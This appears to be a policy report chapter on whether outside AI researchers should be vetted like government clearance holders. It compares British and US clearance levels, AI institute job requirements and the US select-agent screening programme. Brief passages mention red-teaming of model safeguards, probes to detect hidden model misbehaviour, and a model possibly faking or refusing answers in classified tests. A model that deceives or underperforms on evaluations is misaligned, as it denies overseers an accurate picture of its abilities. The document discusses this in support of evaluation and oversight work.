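Both governments vet people more thoroughly the more damage they could do, even if that damage wouldn't involve secret papers. SC and DV also apply to people who could cause the same degree of harm without holding a post with access to secret papers. DV, for example, covers frequent, uncontrolled access to the most sensitive category of nuclear material. The Security Executive Agent defines a sensitive position by the harm its holder could do to national security, whether or not the person sees anything classified.

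Supervision can partly replace vetting. In Britain, a person with only BPSS may in exceptional cases work with SECRET assets under supervision, and an SC holder may sometimes see TOP SECRET material if supervised. The higher level is meant for people who will work unsupervised.

Clearance makes a person eligible to see secrets of a certain grade. To see a particular secret, they must also have a work-related reason, a requirement known as need to know. Jack Teixeira, a junior member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, had a Top Secret clearance for his job maintaining computer systems and used it to read intelligence reports that had nothing to do with that job. Supervisors noticed and told him to stop, but he kept his access. He posted classified documents to the chat platform Discord and was sentenced in 2024 to 15 years in prison.

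People cannot apply for a security clearance themselves. In Britain, vetting begins when a sponsor, normally a government department or a company working for one, identifies a post that requires it. In the United States, a government agency or an approved contractor must sponsor the applicant. Requiring a sponsor limits how many people are vetted and makes someone responsible for monitoring each person afterwards.

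Approval also lapses. A British department can shorten the standard term where day-to-day oversight is weak, as it may be for reservists and subcontractors. In the United States, anyone who left cleared work for more than two years used to need a full new investigation. The ClearanceJobs Blog, a trade publication, explains that under the new rules a person with a clean record can return within three years by submitting a new questionnaire and fingerprints. For absences of three to five years, DCSA also runs selected checks.

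It is hard to say how well vetting works. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023) measured how promptly UKSV did its job, but did not examine whether vetting deters malicious people or keeps them out. Jack Teixeira, who leaked classified documents, had passed vetting at the highest American tier. Vetting may deter some spies from applying, but governments never hear about them, so the benefit is very difficult to estimate.

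### The ladder beside AI access

The RUSI taskforce report by Hurel and colleagues is a starting point for comparing vetting levels with kinds of model access. It gives the risks of each kind of access an indicative rating of high, medium or low. Reading a model's internals rates high for theft and accidental exposure. Changing them rates high for tampering, bypassing safeguards and weaponisation, but medium for theft. The report also suggests that developers tier evaluators' access by clearance or by the scope of the evaluation.

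Hurel and colleagues rate reading activations and reading weights as one category, which is too broad for this purpose because a researcher who sees activations through the developer's interface does not have a copy of the model. The table separates the two and matches each kind of access to a level of vetting according to the harm a dishonest person could do, though the matches are only approximate.

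| Access | Nearest British level | Nearest new US tier | Where the match is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading activations through the developer's interface | BPSS | Low | A researcher might still learn how to defeat the safeguards |
| Fine-tuning a copy that stays on the developer's servers | BPSS for a weak model, SC for one that could help with a serious attack | Low to Moderate | The harm depends on the model more than on the kind of access |
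| Changing the weights of a model that the developer will release | SC or eSC | Moderate to High | Colleagues can review a change before release, which has no close equivalent for a leaked secret |
| Taking away the weights of a highly capable model | DV | High | One leak is irreversible, and vetting cannot make it rare enough if many people hold copies |

Two government practices carry over well to AI model access: vetting people more thoroughly when they could do more damage, and allowing some access under supervision. A researcher who fine-tunes a model on the developer's servers while the developer logs every command is like someone with SC clearance who reads a TOP SECRET file with an official in the room. The need-to-know principle carries over too, since even an evaluator whom the company trusts completely doesn't need the weights if her experiment requires only activations.

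A model's sensitivity can change before a researcher's clearance expires. The UK's Developed Vetting (DV) clearance lasts up to seven years, while openly released models may match today's best model in a fraction of that time. A grade attached to a model would need frequent review, and developers would have to be willing to lower it.

#### Records that companies cannot search

An AI company can carry out the UK's Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS) almost unchanged. The next level, the Counter-Terrorist Check (CTC), is harder to copy because it relies on MI5's files and spent convictions, which private employers generally can't obtain. A company could imitate the interview about debts and relationships, which is the most intrusive part of Developed Vetting (DV). But it couldn't check researchers' answers against intelligence records, which only a government can supply.

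Governments could do the search for them, and Britain already does something like this at airports. Private employers sponsor staff for an Accreditation Check, which covers identity, at least five years of employment and education, and unspent convictions, and includes a search of government records. The employer or airport can do some of the verification itself. The check lasts up to five years if the sponsor keeps supplying data, and 12 months otherwise. It doesn't involve state secrets or a long interview. It seems a better template than SC or DV for outside researchers who will handle the weights of a dangerous model, although it too would work badly for people with little history in Britain.

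#### Too few sponsors

Staff at a government AI institute have an obvious sponsor for a clearance, but university researchers and nonprofit evaluators usually don't unless a government gives them a contract or grant that involves sensitive work. If developers required clearance for deep access, they would in practice be choosing evaluators from government staff and contractors. Those evaluators may be very good, but the public would get fewer assessments from people independent of both the companies and the state.

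Developers could act as sponsors if a government allowed it, but the Mandelson case shows the risk of giving a sponsor too much power. The Foreign Office, as sponsor, cleared Mandelson against the vetting officer's advice. A developer with the same discretion could turn away a critic even if vetting officers had found no problem. An outside vetting body could instead make the security decision and tell the developer only the result.

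Confidentiality is another reason to keep vetting files from the developer. In *Closing Statement on the Humble Address*, Jones (2026) told Parliament that the government would never publish what people disclose in vetting, because applicants would then stop answering frankly. An evaluator would have similar reasons to hold back if her account of a past addiction went to the company whose model she was about to criticise.

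#### Criteria written for state secrets

SEAD 4 was written for people who work for the American government, but some of its guidelines would suit AI research with little change. Past misuse of computer systems, careless handling of confidential material and undisclosed outside work are all directly relevant to whether someone should have a model's weights. Allegiance to the United States makes much less sense as a condition for a British evaluator, or for anyone testing a model made in France.

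The guidelines also omit motives that matter in this field. None of them specifically addresses a researcher who would publish a model's weights out of a belief that all models should be open, or one who hopes to take a developer's methods to a rival American company. An adjudicator could consider some of these cases under personal conduct or outside activities, but only if the person had already done something that revealed the intention.

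The rule about doubt is the hardest to transfer to AI. When a government refuses Vera, it can often give the post to another qualified person, and it accepts that it will turn away many people who would have done no harm. But few people can do a difficult white-box evaluation. If the only suitable evaluator has an aunt in St Petersburg, refusing her may leave the model without a proper outside test, and a dangerous flaw could go unnoticed. Under a sensible rule for AI, vetters would first check whether she could do the work without ever holding the weights, then weigh the loss of her evaluation against the risk of a leak.

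## Clearance requirements at government AI institutes

Some governments employ their own AI evaluators and have had to decide how thoroughly to vet them. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests powerful models before release and publishes vetting requirements in its job advertisements. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST, does similar work. The advertisements are mostly for employees, but a government would have little reason to vet a visiting researcher doing the same job much more or less strictly.

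In both countries, the level of vetting depends mainly on how much a job involves classified information and intelligence agencies, and seems to depend much less on how deep the job's access to a model is.

### The British default

AISI's standard terms require a criminal record check and the Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS) before appointment. AISI also has a "strong preference" for people eligible for the Counter-Terrorist Check (CTC), which adds a check against MI5's records. It says the job advertisement will state any higher requirement. AISI used these terms in a late-2025 notice, which WeAreDevelopers reposted as *Research Scientist, Open Source Technical Safeguards*, and again a year later in its *Expression of Interest- Cyber & Autonomous Systems Team*.

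The AI Security Institute's *Careers* page says that AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and can sponsor their visas. Applicants for non-technical posts must meet the civil service's nationality rules, for example by having Commonwealth citizenship or settled status. The rules are looser for technical staff, who work most closely with the models, presumably because AISI would otherwise struggle to find enough skilled researchers.

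The preference for CTC eligibility may still count against people new to Britain, because CTC usually requires at least two years of recent residence there, according to the careers page. AISI doesn't say how much weight it gives the preference when a better-qualified applicant has just arrived.

### Which British teams ask for more

The table covers notices from 2025 and 2026. "Default" means the criminal record check and BPSS, with CTC eligibility preferred. By November 2026 AISI listed no open technical roles, though its cyber team still accepted expressions of interest.

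| Team | Deadline or year | Clearance | UK residence stated | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Transparency | June 2026 | Default | None | Detecting hidden misbehaviour, partly with white-box methods |
| Misuse Red Team | September 2026 | Default | None | Attacking models' safeguards |
| Cyber and Autonomous Systems | Open in November 2026 | Default | None | Testing models' hacking ability before release |
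| Agentic AI Risk Modelling | March 2026 | SC preferred, DV possible | 2 years for SC, about 5 for DV | Working out how humans could lose control of AI |
| Strategic Awareness | 2025 | SC, and willingness to undergo DV | At least 2 years for SC | Analysing AI trends for government |
| Security Engineering | July 2026 | SC | Normally 5 years | Protecting AISI's research systems |
| Chem-Bio (risk thresholds) | 2025 | DV | None, but "largely restricted to UK nationals" | Defining which AI abilities would signal danger |
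| Chem-Bio (biological models) | September 2026 | SC, then DV | Normally 5 years for SC, about 10 for DV | Testing models that design proteins and similar tools |

AISI asks only for the default checks for its Model Transparency post, which is the closest to the white-box research that outsiders want to do. The *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* notice describes using probes (classifiers trained on activations) to find misalignment that doesn't show in the model's behaviour. The team also compares unedited reasoning from several developers' models and may review the developers' safety arguments before they decide whether to release a model.

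That is good evidence that a government can accept light vetting for sensitive research on models, but weaker evidence that it would accept the same for access to the weights of the best commercial models. Some of the team's experiments use open-weight models, which anyone can download, and AISI does not specify which models its staff probe. The reasoning records are stronger evidence, because developers usually don't release them to the public.

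According to the institute's *Misuse Red Team* notice, the team's members develop automated attacks on safeguards and study how to defend fine-tuning services against abuse. They might seem to need a higher clearance, because a dishonest member could sell an attack before the developer fixed the weakness. The comparison with government vetting suggested Security Check (SC) for people who fine-tune a model that could help with a serious attack, so AISI's requirement is less strict. AISI may be relying partly on supervision, since its staff work in a team and at least partly on its own systems.

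Some of the heaviest vetting applies to work that needs little access to a model. The 2025 Chem-Bio post in AISI's *Research Scientist* notice involved setting risk thresholds, studying how scientists use AI and considering what a language model should refuse to answer. Someone could do much of this work with an ordinary chat window. But AISI required Developed Vetting (DV), citing the sensitivity of the work, and made an exception to its usual practice of accepting applicants of any nationality.

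AISI's later Chem-Bio job, advertised as *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, involves more work on the models themselves. The notice says the team expects to work more closely with the security services over the following year. The application form asks whether candidates are citizens of a country in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the UK, the US, Canada, Australia or New Zealand). AISI does not explain how it uses the answers.

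Two mainly analytical posts at the institute follow the same pattern, with stricter clearance requirements than the Misuse Red Team's. The *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations* notice offers new staff access to expertise from the national security community, and the *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness* notice describes a team that briefs senior officials.

The security engineer is an exception. The institute's *Frontier Research Engineer, Security* notice requires SC for someone who will help manage logins, cryptographic keys and the separation between systems. AISI doesn't give a reason, but the job seems to warrant SC even if the engineer never reads a classified document. Someone who controls the keys could expose what several developers have entrusted to the institute, while a researcher usually sees only the material for their own projects.

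AISI's figures for UK residence are inconsistent. For SC, its careers page gives two years or more, while the July and September notices give five. A researcher who moved to Britain three years ago would seem eligible under the first figure but not the second. For DV, the March notice gives about five years and the careers page at least ten. The figures are not absolute, but an applicant who reads the stricter one may never ask about exceptions. AISI could prevent this by publishing one figure for each level and explaining when it accepts less.

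### The Alan Turing Institute's security posts

The Alan Turing Institute is Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Its defence and security programme works with government partners and often has stricter vetting than AISI.

In June 2026 the Alan Turing Institute advertised for a researcher to study how AI could help attackers break into computer systems. Applicants had to be eligible for Developed Vetting (DV). They also had to state their current nationality, nationality at birth, any other nationality, town of birth and where they had lived for the past ten years. The institute would not process applications without these details. Government defence and security bodies would then separately check the successful candidate.

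The Turing warned that restrictions from its partners could limit a person's eligibility based on their past nationalities, foreign connections and birthplace. Someone born in Tehran might therefore fail to qualify, even after thirty years as a British citizen and whatever their record. AISI's Misuse Red Team also builds attacks, but takes applicants of any nationality with a baseline check. Attack research is sensitive in both places, so the difference probably comes from the Turing's government partners and the information they share.

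Clearance requirements vary across the Turing's other security posts. One on protecting old industrial control systems needs SC eligibility. An intelligence analysis post needs SC eligibility and an additional check by the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research body. A national security data scientist needs DV.

### The American centre

CAISI recently changed its name to CAISSI, after President Trump ordered the government to call AI "super intelligence" (Dinner, 2026, *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself*). The vacancy notices described here use the old name.

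Unlike AISI, the centre employs only US citizens. On 30 September 2026 it listed six teams, and none was hiring. Its earlier notices fall into two groups.

| Post | Clearance in the notice | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Senior offensive-cyber specialist | Must already hold TS/SCI | Comparing models' abilities with real attackers' methods |
| Lead for chemical and biological tests of language models | Must already hold TS/SCI | Designing tests and coordinating with other agencies |
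| Evaluator of biological AI models | None listed | Adapting and testing biological models |
| Agent Security researcher | None listed | Attacking AI agents to find weaknesses |
| Frontier Assessment technical staff | None listed | Measuring what American and foreign models can do |

TS/SCI is a Top Secret clearance with access to sensitive compartmented information, which is mostly intelligence that agencies restrict further to protect their sources and methods. CAISI asked for a cyber specialist who already held this clearance because the duties "require immediate access to classified intelligence". It gave the same reason in a May 2026 notice, *Biologist, Lead for Large Language Model Chemical-Biological Security Evaluations*.

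The two biology posts are the most useful comparison. CAISI expected its evaluator of biological models to adapt the models, which probably takes deeper technical access than writing test questions for a language model. It listed a financial disclosure and drug testing among the conditions but no clearance. It did the same for the Agent Security post, which it advertised in February 2026, and for the Frontier Assessment post, even though the Frontier Assessment team works on national security risks. CAISI could still ask some of these employees to get a clearance later.

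Requiring an existing clearance narrows the field much more than requiring one eventually. AISI tells applicants for its SC and DV posts in security engineering and biological models that it will sponsor them for SC, so a university biologist can get the job first and be vetted afterwards. The same biologist could not apply to lead CAISI's language-model tests unless she already had a clearance from a previous government or contractor job. CAISI issued these notices under special hiring powers for occupations in which NIST has a severe shortage of candidates. For posts that can stay vacant during vetting, CAISI would have more people to choose from if it sponsored the best applicant for clearance.

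### Nuclear and biological tests at the Energy Department

CAISI can rely on other agencies for some classified testing. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes a group called TRAINS that brings together experts from several departments and agencies, including the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and the Energy Department, whose laboratories design and maintain American nuclear weapons.

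CAISI's agreements with developers allow testing in classified environments, according to NIST (2026). Developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, and evaluators from across the government may take part in the tests. Classified testing lets a weapons scientist question a model without revealing to the developer which questions matter.

Clearances are hard to avoid when evaluating nuclear risks. US law treats information about nuclear weapon design as classified from the moment someone creates it, even outside the government. An evaluator who knows whether a model's answer about weapon design is correct therefore probably knows classified information, and a correct answer may itself be classified. Weapons work at laboratories such as Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore typically requires a Q clearance, which is normally limited to US citizens.

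Researchers without clearance can do more in biological tests, because much of the relevant science is public. In 2024 OpenAI and Los Alamos announced a study of how much a model could help people with routine laboratory tasks, which stood in for more dangerous ones. Growing harmless cells takes some of the same practical skills as growing a pathogen, and neither the participants nor the people grading their work need classified information.

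### The EU's AI Office

The EU relies more on independence than on clearance. Under its AI Act, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can appoint experts to evaluate general-purpose models and can request access that includes source code. The experts must have relevant expertise, be independent of AI developers and keep what they learn confidential. The Act doesn't require a particular clearance, although the Commission could ask for one where classified information is involved. EU staff rules normally require the AI Office's own employees to be citizens of a member state.

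### Why institutes ask for clearance

**Classified threat information** is the reason CAISI gives most plainly for requiring clearance. A language model might describe a way to make a toxin that alarms a chemist, while intelligence analysts know that the method has failed every group that tried it. An answer that looks unremarkable might supply the one step a hostile group is missing. Evaluators who know about such cases can write better tests and judge the results better, but they need a clearance to learn about them.

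**Work with intelligence agencies** can require clearance even when an evaluator needs little classified information. Officials who discuss an AI test may mention an agency's sources or methods in passing, so they prefer everyone in the room to have clearance. This may explain why some of AISI's analysts face more vetting than its red team. CAISI also has close ties with the intelligence community.

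Protecting **developers' secrets** is the reason for requiring clearance that is most relevant to deep access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that, for tests of its safeguards against biological misuse, the company gave AISI unreleased versions of the safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, internal policy guidance and the reasoning of the models that monitor users. OpenAI also switched off certain protections so that AISI could test others separately. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI fixed some of the vulnerabilities by changing its product or retraining its classifiers.

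A leak of that material could have helped attackers and competitors. But a company's secrets do not become state secrets when a government body receives them, and a contract can protect them without a clearance. OpenAI did not say how AISI had vetted the testers, who included biosecurity specialists and red-teamers. AISI's notices suggest that handling developers' confidential material does not by itself require a researcher to be cleared above the default level.

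Only one of the three reasons for clearance, protecting developers' secrets, normally applies to plain white-box research. For example, a researcher training a probe to detect when a model is lying needs the model's activations and a set of true and false statements, which could be about capital cities. She doesn't need intelligence about a terrorist group's plans, and intelligence officers don't need to attend her meetings.

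If the researcher wants to know whether a developer has really removed a model's knowledge of nerve agents, her test questions could be sensitive even though her methods are the same. She could do most of the work with harmless questions and leave the dangerous ones to someone with clearance.

Governments already vet people for the damage they could do as well as for access to secrets, which is a better argument for vetting white-box researchers who could take the weights. AISI's security engineer post is consistent with this reasoning. This argument would justify clearance for a few people who can copy the weights or control the systems that hold them. A developer that required SC for people who only read activations through a controlled interface would be asking more of outsiders than AISI appears to ask of its own Model Transparency team.

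### Working with an institute without clearance

Outsiders can work with these institutes in several ways. AISI's Model Transparency team says its staff may work with METR and FAR, a nonprofit AI safety organisation, and its Misuse Red Team may work with the security company Gray Swan. AISI also mentions consulting contracts and secondments (in which an employer lends a member of staff). It doesn't publish separate vetting rules for these, so a secondee would probably face the same checks as an employee doing the same work.

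Researchers funded by grants have less contact with secret information. AISI's Alignment Project, which began in July 2025 with about £15 million, funds researchers elsewhere to study how to keep AI systems under control. A grant holder can stay at a university and work on open-weight models, where security services and developers have little to protect. But the results may not hold for the most capable commercial models. AISI could partly make up for this by having its own staff repeat promising experiments on models that the grant holder can't use.

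In December 2025 CAISI listed guest researcher arrangements and nonprofit collaborations as ways to get involved, but did not say what guests might see. Its Applied Systems team also takes part in a National Academies programme that places visiting researchers in federal laboratories. Another NIST programme brings in people from universities. SURA's *NIST PREP AI Computer Scientist*, a notice for work on AI measurement, lists US citizenship as a preference. These routes may therefore be open to some people whom CAISI could not employ.

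Researchers can divide a project that has a classified part. An uncleared researcher writes the testing software, chooses the statistics and tries them out on harmless questions. A cleared colleague then runs the software on the sensitive questions inside a classified system, marks the answers, and returns a result that officials have approved for release.

Anthropic has worked in a similar way with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. In 2025, the two announced that they had developed a filter to detect dangerous conversations about nuclear weapons. NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs at a classification level that its technical staff were allowed to see, so they could build the filter without learning the secrets on which the list was based.

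Dividing the work makes mistakes harder to find. If a model scores badly on the classified questions, it may lack the knowledge, it may be refusing or faking its answers, or the software may have failed. The researcher who wrote the software would normally read the answers to find the cause, but only the cleared colleague can read these. Running the harmless questions inside the classified system as well helps. If the model's scores on them match its scores outside, the software is probably working, and the colleague can concentrate on the classified answers.

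## The precedent of screening scientists who handle dangerous pathogens

Most research on dangerous pathogens is unclassified, and universities do much of it, so few of the scientists involved need a security clearance. But since 2003 the United States has required an FBI check for everyone who works with the germs and toxins it considers most dangerous. The check is much less extensive than a clearance investigation, and it covers staff at both private and government laboratories. It is probably the closest existing model for a government check on outside AI researchers.

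### How the rules began

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria by telephone. He used a forged letterhead to pass off his home as a laboratory. No law prohibited him from having the bacteria, according to *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?* (Morse, 2015). The supplier became suspicious when Harris called to complain about the delivery delay. Police found the vials unopened in his car, and he pleaded guilty to wire fraud.

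From 1997, laboratories had to register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) if they sent or received listed pathogens, but not if they only stored them. In the autumn of 2001, after someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and politicians, the FBI asked CDC which laboratories held anthrax. CDC's list was probably incomplete because it covered only laboratories that had transferred the bacterium since 1997. Laws passed in 2001 and 2002 extended registration to anyone who possesses or uses a listed pathogen, and introduced checks on individuals.

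### The list and the registered institution

The resulting scheme, the Federal Select Agent Program, covers a government list of pathogens and poisons called "select agents and toxins", including the anthrax bacterium, Ebola virus and ricin. The CDC regulates those that threaten people, the Department of Agriculture regulates those that threaten animals or plants, and the two share responsibility for some. Tier 1 contains those with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and mass casualties.

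The government must review the list at least every two years. A rule in the Federal Register (2024) removed three species of Brucella, which cause a disease that people mostly catch from livestock, and moved Nipah virus up to Tier 1. The changes took effect in January 2025.

A scientist can join the programme only through an institution, which registers and tells the government which agents it will hold, who will handle them, in which rooms and for what purpose. Inspectors visit before the institution receives a certificate, which it normally has to renew every three years. It also appoints a Responsible Official, who answers to the government for its compliance.

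### The security risk assessment, step by step

The FBI's check on each person is called a security risk assessment. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Risk Assessments* describes how to apply:

1. The Responsible Official adds the researcher to the institution's registration. The researcher must have a legitimate need for access.
2. CDC or the Department of Agriculture issues an identifying number for the researcher.
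3. The researcher completes a form called FD-961, which covers criminal history, drug use, mental health, military discharge and immigration status, and has two sets of fingerprints taken.
4. The Responsible Official reviews and signs the form, and the institution sends everything to an FBI office in West Virginia.

FBI analysts then check the fingerprints and personal details against many databases. The FBI's *Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group (BRAG) Security Risk Assessment (SRA) Overview* (2024) lists criminal and court records, immigration files, military and veterans' mental health records, Canadian police data, terrorist watchlists and the FBI's own classified databases. A commercial screening company can search only some of the court records. The published procedure includes no routine interview with the applicant, neighbours or friends.

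The analysts are looking for a fixed set of facts. A "restricted person" under the 2001 law is someone who:

- is under indictment for, or has a conviction for, a crime punishable by more than a year in prison;
- is a fugitive from justice;
- unlawfully uses controlled drugs;
- is in the United States unlawfully;
- has a formal ruling of mental incapacity or dangerousness against them, or a past commitment to a mental institution;
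- is a citizen of a country that the US government has designated as a sponsor of terrorism, unless they are a permanent US resident;
- acts for such a country's government, or belongs to or acts for a terrorist organisation;
- has a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces.

The 2002 law added grounds that require only reasonable suspicion. The government can limit or deny access to anyone whom a federal law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects of committing a terrorist crime, being knowingly involved with a violent organisation or being a foreign agent.

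The FBI reports its finding to CDC or the Department of Agriculture, which grants or refuses access. The researcher can appeal. Approval lasts three years, during which the FBI receives an automatic notice if an approved person is arrested. The FBI also enrols all foreign-born applicants in a Homeland Security service that reports later matches to their records.

Because the grounds are fixed, applicants can mostly predict the result. Vera, the invented applicant with student debts and an aunt in St Petersburg, would have no trouble, since neither is a ground for refusal. A Chinese citizen with a valid visa isn't barred by nationality either. But fixed grounds can exclude people for reasons that have little to do with bioterrorism. Someone who used marijuana in the past year can be refused even if it is legal in their state.

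### Eighteen refusals in a year

The Federal Select Agent Program had 230 registered institutions and 8,902 people with approval, according to its 2024 annual report, the latest listed in CDC's *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports* as of July 2026. During 2024 the programme granted 4,210 approvals, including renewals, and the FBI identified 18 restricted persons, or roughly one refusal for every 235 decisions. Four of the 18 appealed unsuccessfully.

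| Reason for refusal in 2024 | People |
|---|---|
| Unlawfully in the United States | 7 |
| Conviction for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison | 6 |
| Unlawful drug use | 3 |
| Formal ruling about mental condition | 1 |
| Under indictment | 1 |

None of the 18 was refused as a suspected terrorist or foreign agent. The long-term refusal rate is similar. By July 2024, the FBI had completed 88,536 assessments and restricted 500 people, or about 0.6%.

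A low refusal rate can mean that the check deters dangerous people from applying, that institutions screen them out first, that there are hardly any of them, or that the check misses them. The figures don't show which of these explanations apply, but they do show that a government can run such a check without turning away many applicants, although people who expect to fail presumably don't apply.

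FBI background checks do little to prevent accidents and record-keeping errors like those laboratories reported in 2024. Laboratories reported no thefts, nine losses and 273 releases, a category that includes needle injuries, spills and animal bites. Eight of the nine losses were record-keeping problems, and none of the releases caused illness. Unregistered laboratories, such as hospital laboratories that find a listed germ in a patient's sample, reported 190 of the releases.

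### Bruce Ivins and what his vetting missed

The 2001 anthrax letters infected 22 people and killed five. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland. If the FBI was right, a biodefense researcher carried out the country's worst biological attack.

Ivins died by suicide in 2008, when the Justice Department was about to seek an indictment, so no jury weighed the evidence. The department's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) sets out the case against him and explains why investigators eliminated an earlier suspect, Steven Hatfill, another scientist who had worked at the institute. Hatfill had spent years under public suspicion, and the government paid him a settlement worth several million dollars.

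In 2009 a federal judge authorised a panel of psychiatric and forensic experts to study Ivins's mental health and what could be learned from it, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Amerithrax Case*. The panel reported in March 2011 that his decades of mental problems should have disqualified him from his post. He had told mental health professionals about break-ins he had committed years earlier. According to The Washington Times (2011), the panel found two failures in his vetting: Ivins left his mental illness off medical forms, and officials did not follow up on troubling behaviour. Good Morning America quotes the panel's finding that the disqualifying information was "readily available in the medical record" had anyone pursued it.

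The panel's work has weaknesses. Its members read Ivins's file knowing he had been accused of the attack, which makes warning signs look clearer than they would have at the time. They also treated his psychiatric history as more circumstantial evidence of guilt. A commentary in The Hospitalist objected that psychiatrists who mix clinical and law-enforcement roles risk bias. A separate scientific review found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove Ivins was responsible, as KUNC (2011) reported. If he did not send the letters, his case shows that a troubled man held a sensitive job, but not that better vetting would have prevented the attack.

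The FBI's current check would probably not have kept Ivins out. He was still working at the institute years after the checks began in 2003, so he presumably passed one. A conviction or a commitment to a mental institution can disqualify someone, but a confession to a therapist or ordinary psychiatric treatment does not.

To catch him, a check would have to include medical records, and it would also flag many other people. Roughly one American adult in five has a mental illness in any given year. If that rate held among the 8,902 people now approved, about 1,800 would have a condition for a reviewer to consider. Some would avoid treatment to keep their records clean, which might make laboratories less safe. The break-ins seem a better reason for concern than the illness, because they were deliberate acts against other people.

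### The 2009 advice against a national programme

After the government named Ivins, it asked its biosecurity advisory board whether everyone who handles select agents should go through a personnel reliability programme. Such programmes began in nuclear and chemical weapons work. They may combine background investigations with psychological tests, medical examinations, drug tests, polygraphs and credit checks, and repeat many of these for as long as the person has access.

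In *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009), the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity advised against a national personnel reliability programme. It argued that the rules were already much stronger than in 2001, that there was little evidence the extra checks worked, and that they would drive good scientists away. Talented young researchers could choose other subjects, and some work might move to countries with looser rules. The board thought the lost research could harm public health and security more than a dishonest insider would.

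Psychological tests can detect major mental illness, but the board judged that identifying someone with malicious intent was extremely difficult, if not impossible. It also saw little use in credit checks, because laboratories employ both graduate students and tenured professors, and nobody had an objective way to judge reliability from their very different debts. Security clearances were expensive, took months and, in the board's view, would put off academics. Medical examinations were useful for safety but not for identifying spies or thieves.

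The board recommended that laboratories verify applicants' work histories by talking to former employers, instead of relying on letters, and make it normal for staff to report worrying behaviour. Many of the people it consulted considered engaged managers and close-knit teams the best protection against insider threats. The board had no stronger evidence for this than for the tests it rejected, though good management costs less and drives fewer people away. It also represented researchers, who would have borne the burden of a national programme, and it had not been briefed on how Ivins was vetted.

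An AI developer that adds a credit check or personality test to its screening of outside researchers would be copying a measure whose value the board could not establish, even for people who handle Ebola.

### Extra checks for Tier 1

The government chose a level of screening between the FBI check and a full reliability programme. The board had urged it to shorten the list of dangerous pathogens or divide it by risk. In 2010 President Obama ordered officials to create Tier 1 for the riskiest pathogens and to consider stricter protection for them. He warned in the order, which CustomsMobile reprints, that the burden of compliance could discourage legitimate research.

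Since a rule change in 2012, institutions with Tier 1 agents have had to assess each person's suitability before giving them access, in addition to the FBI check. They must keep assessing the person for as long as the access lasts. Staff have to know how to report anything that could affect their own or a colleague's ability to work safely and securely with the agents. Each institution decides what its assessment includes, so one laboratory may rely on references and a conversation while another orders psychological tests. At the end of 2024, 119 of the 230 registered institutions held Tier 1 agents.

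Continuing assessment is needed because, as in the Ding case at Google, someone who passes screening may still be a threat. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) noted that people accused or convicted in several major American espionage and terrorism cases had already passed screening. Colleagues who see someone every day may notice changes that no database records. But they can also be mistaken or report someone out of dislike, so the advisory board wanted to protect both people who report in good faith and people who are reported maliciously.

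### What the rules did to research

In 2010, Dias and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* of what happened to American research after the new laws. They compared papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after 2002, including who wrote them and how much US funding the work received. As a control, they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that is not on the list.

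The field grew after 2002, with more papers each year, more researchers writing them and more organisations working together. The team did not find that research had become concentrated in a few institutions. However, authors left the field faster than before, which did not happen with *Klebsiella*, and papers per million dollars fell sharply. The table uses the team's figures, which Grant reports for anthrax in *Biosecurity laws hobble research* and Morse reports for all three organisms. The last two columns are calculated from these figures.

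| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 | Rise in cost per paper | Rise relative to *Klebsiella* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times | 3.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times | 1.5 times |
| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times | – |

Papers on the control, an unregulated germ, also became more expensive to produce. After adjusting for that, the rise in cost is fairly modest for Ebola but still large for anthrax.

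The rules are unlikely to explain all of the remaining change. Funding for anthrax and Ebola research soared after the attacks, and a field tends to spend money less efficiently when its funding rises suddenly. Some of the money goes on buildings and training newcomers, and papers appear years after the grants. Governments also wanted vaccines and drugs, which cost far more to develop per paper than basic research. *Klebsiella* research had no comparable boom, so using it as a control cannot remove these effects. Morse also thinks the rules alone cannot account for the change, though he helped design the original rules.

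Screening individuals was probably a small part of any burden the rules imposed. Elizabeth Casman, who led the analysis, told Grant that researchers complained mostly about paperwork, and that money went to guards, cameras and walls. Laboratories had to record precise volumes even when they moved a sample from one container to another. An Army virologist said that new staff waited six to nine months to enter a high-containment laboratory, but the Army adds its own psychological and medical tests.

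For AI, this suggests keeping the check on researchers separate from the rules about what they do afterwards. To get a three-year approval, a researcher fills in one form and gives fingerprints. Having to log every handling of a model by hand would take them time every day, although software can do much of that logging automatically, which was never possible for pipetting in a lab.

The number of people in the programme has also fallen by about a third since the end of 2012, when, by Morse's count, it had more than 400 registered facilities and over 13,000 individuals. The burden may have contributed, but so may changes to the list and to funding.

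### A list of germs and a list of models

An AI model that could help someone make a biological weapon resembles a select agent in that defensive research needs access to the same thing that makes an attack possible. But regulators would find it much harder to list the models that should be covered than to list dangerous pathogens and toxins.

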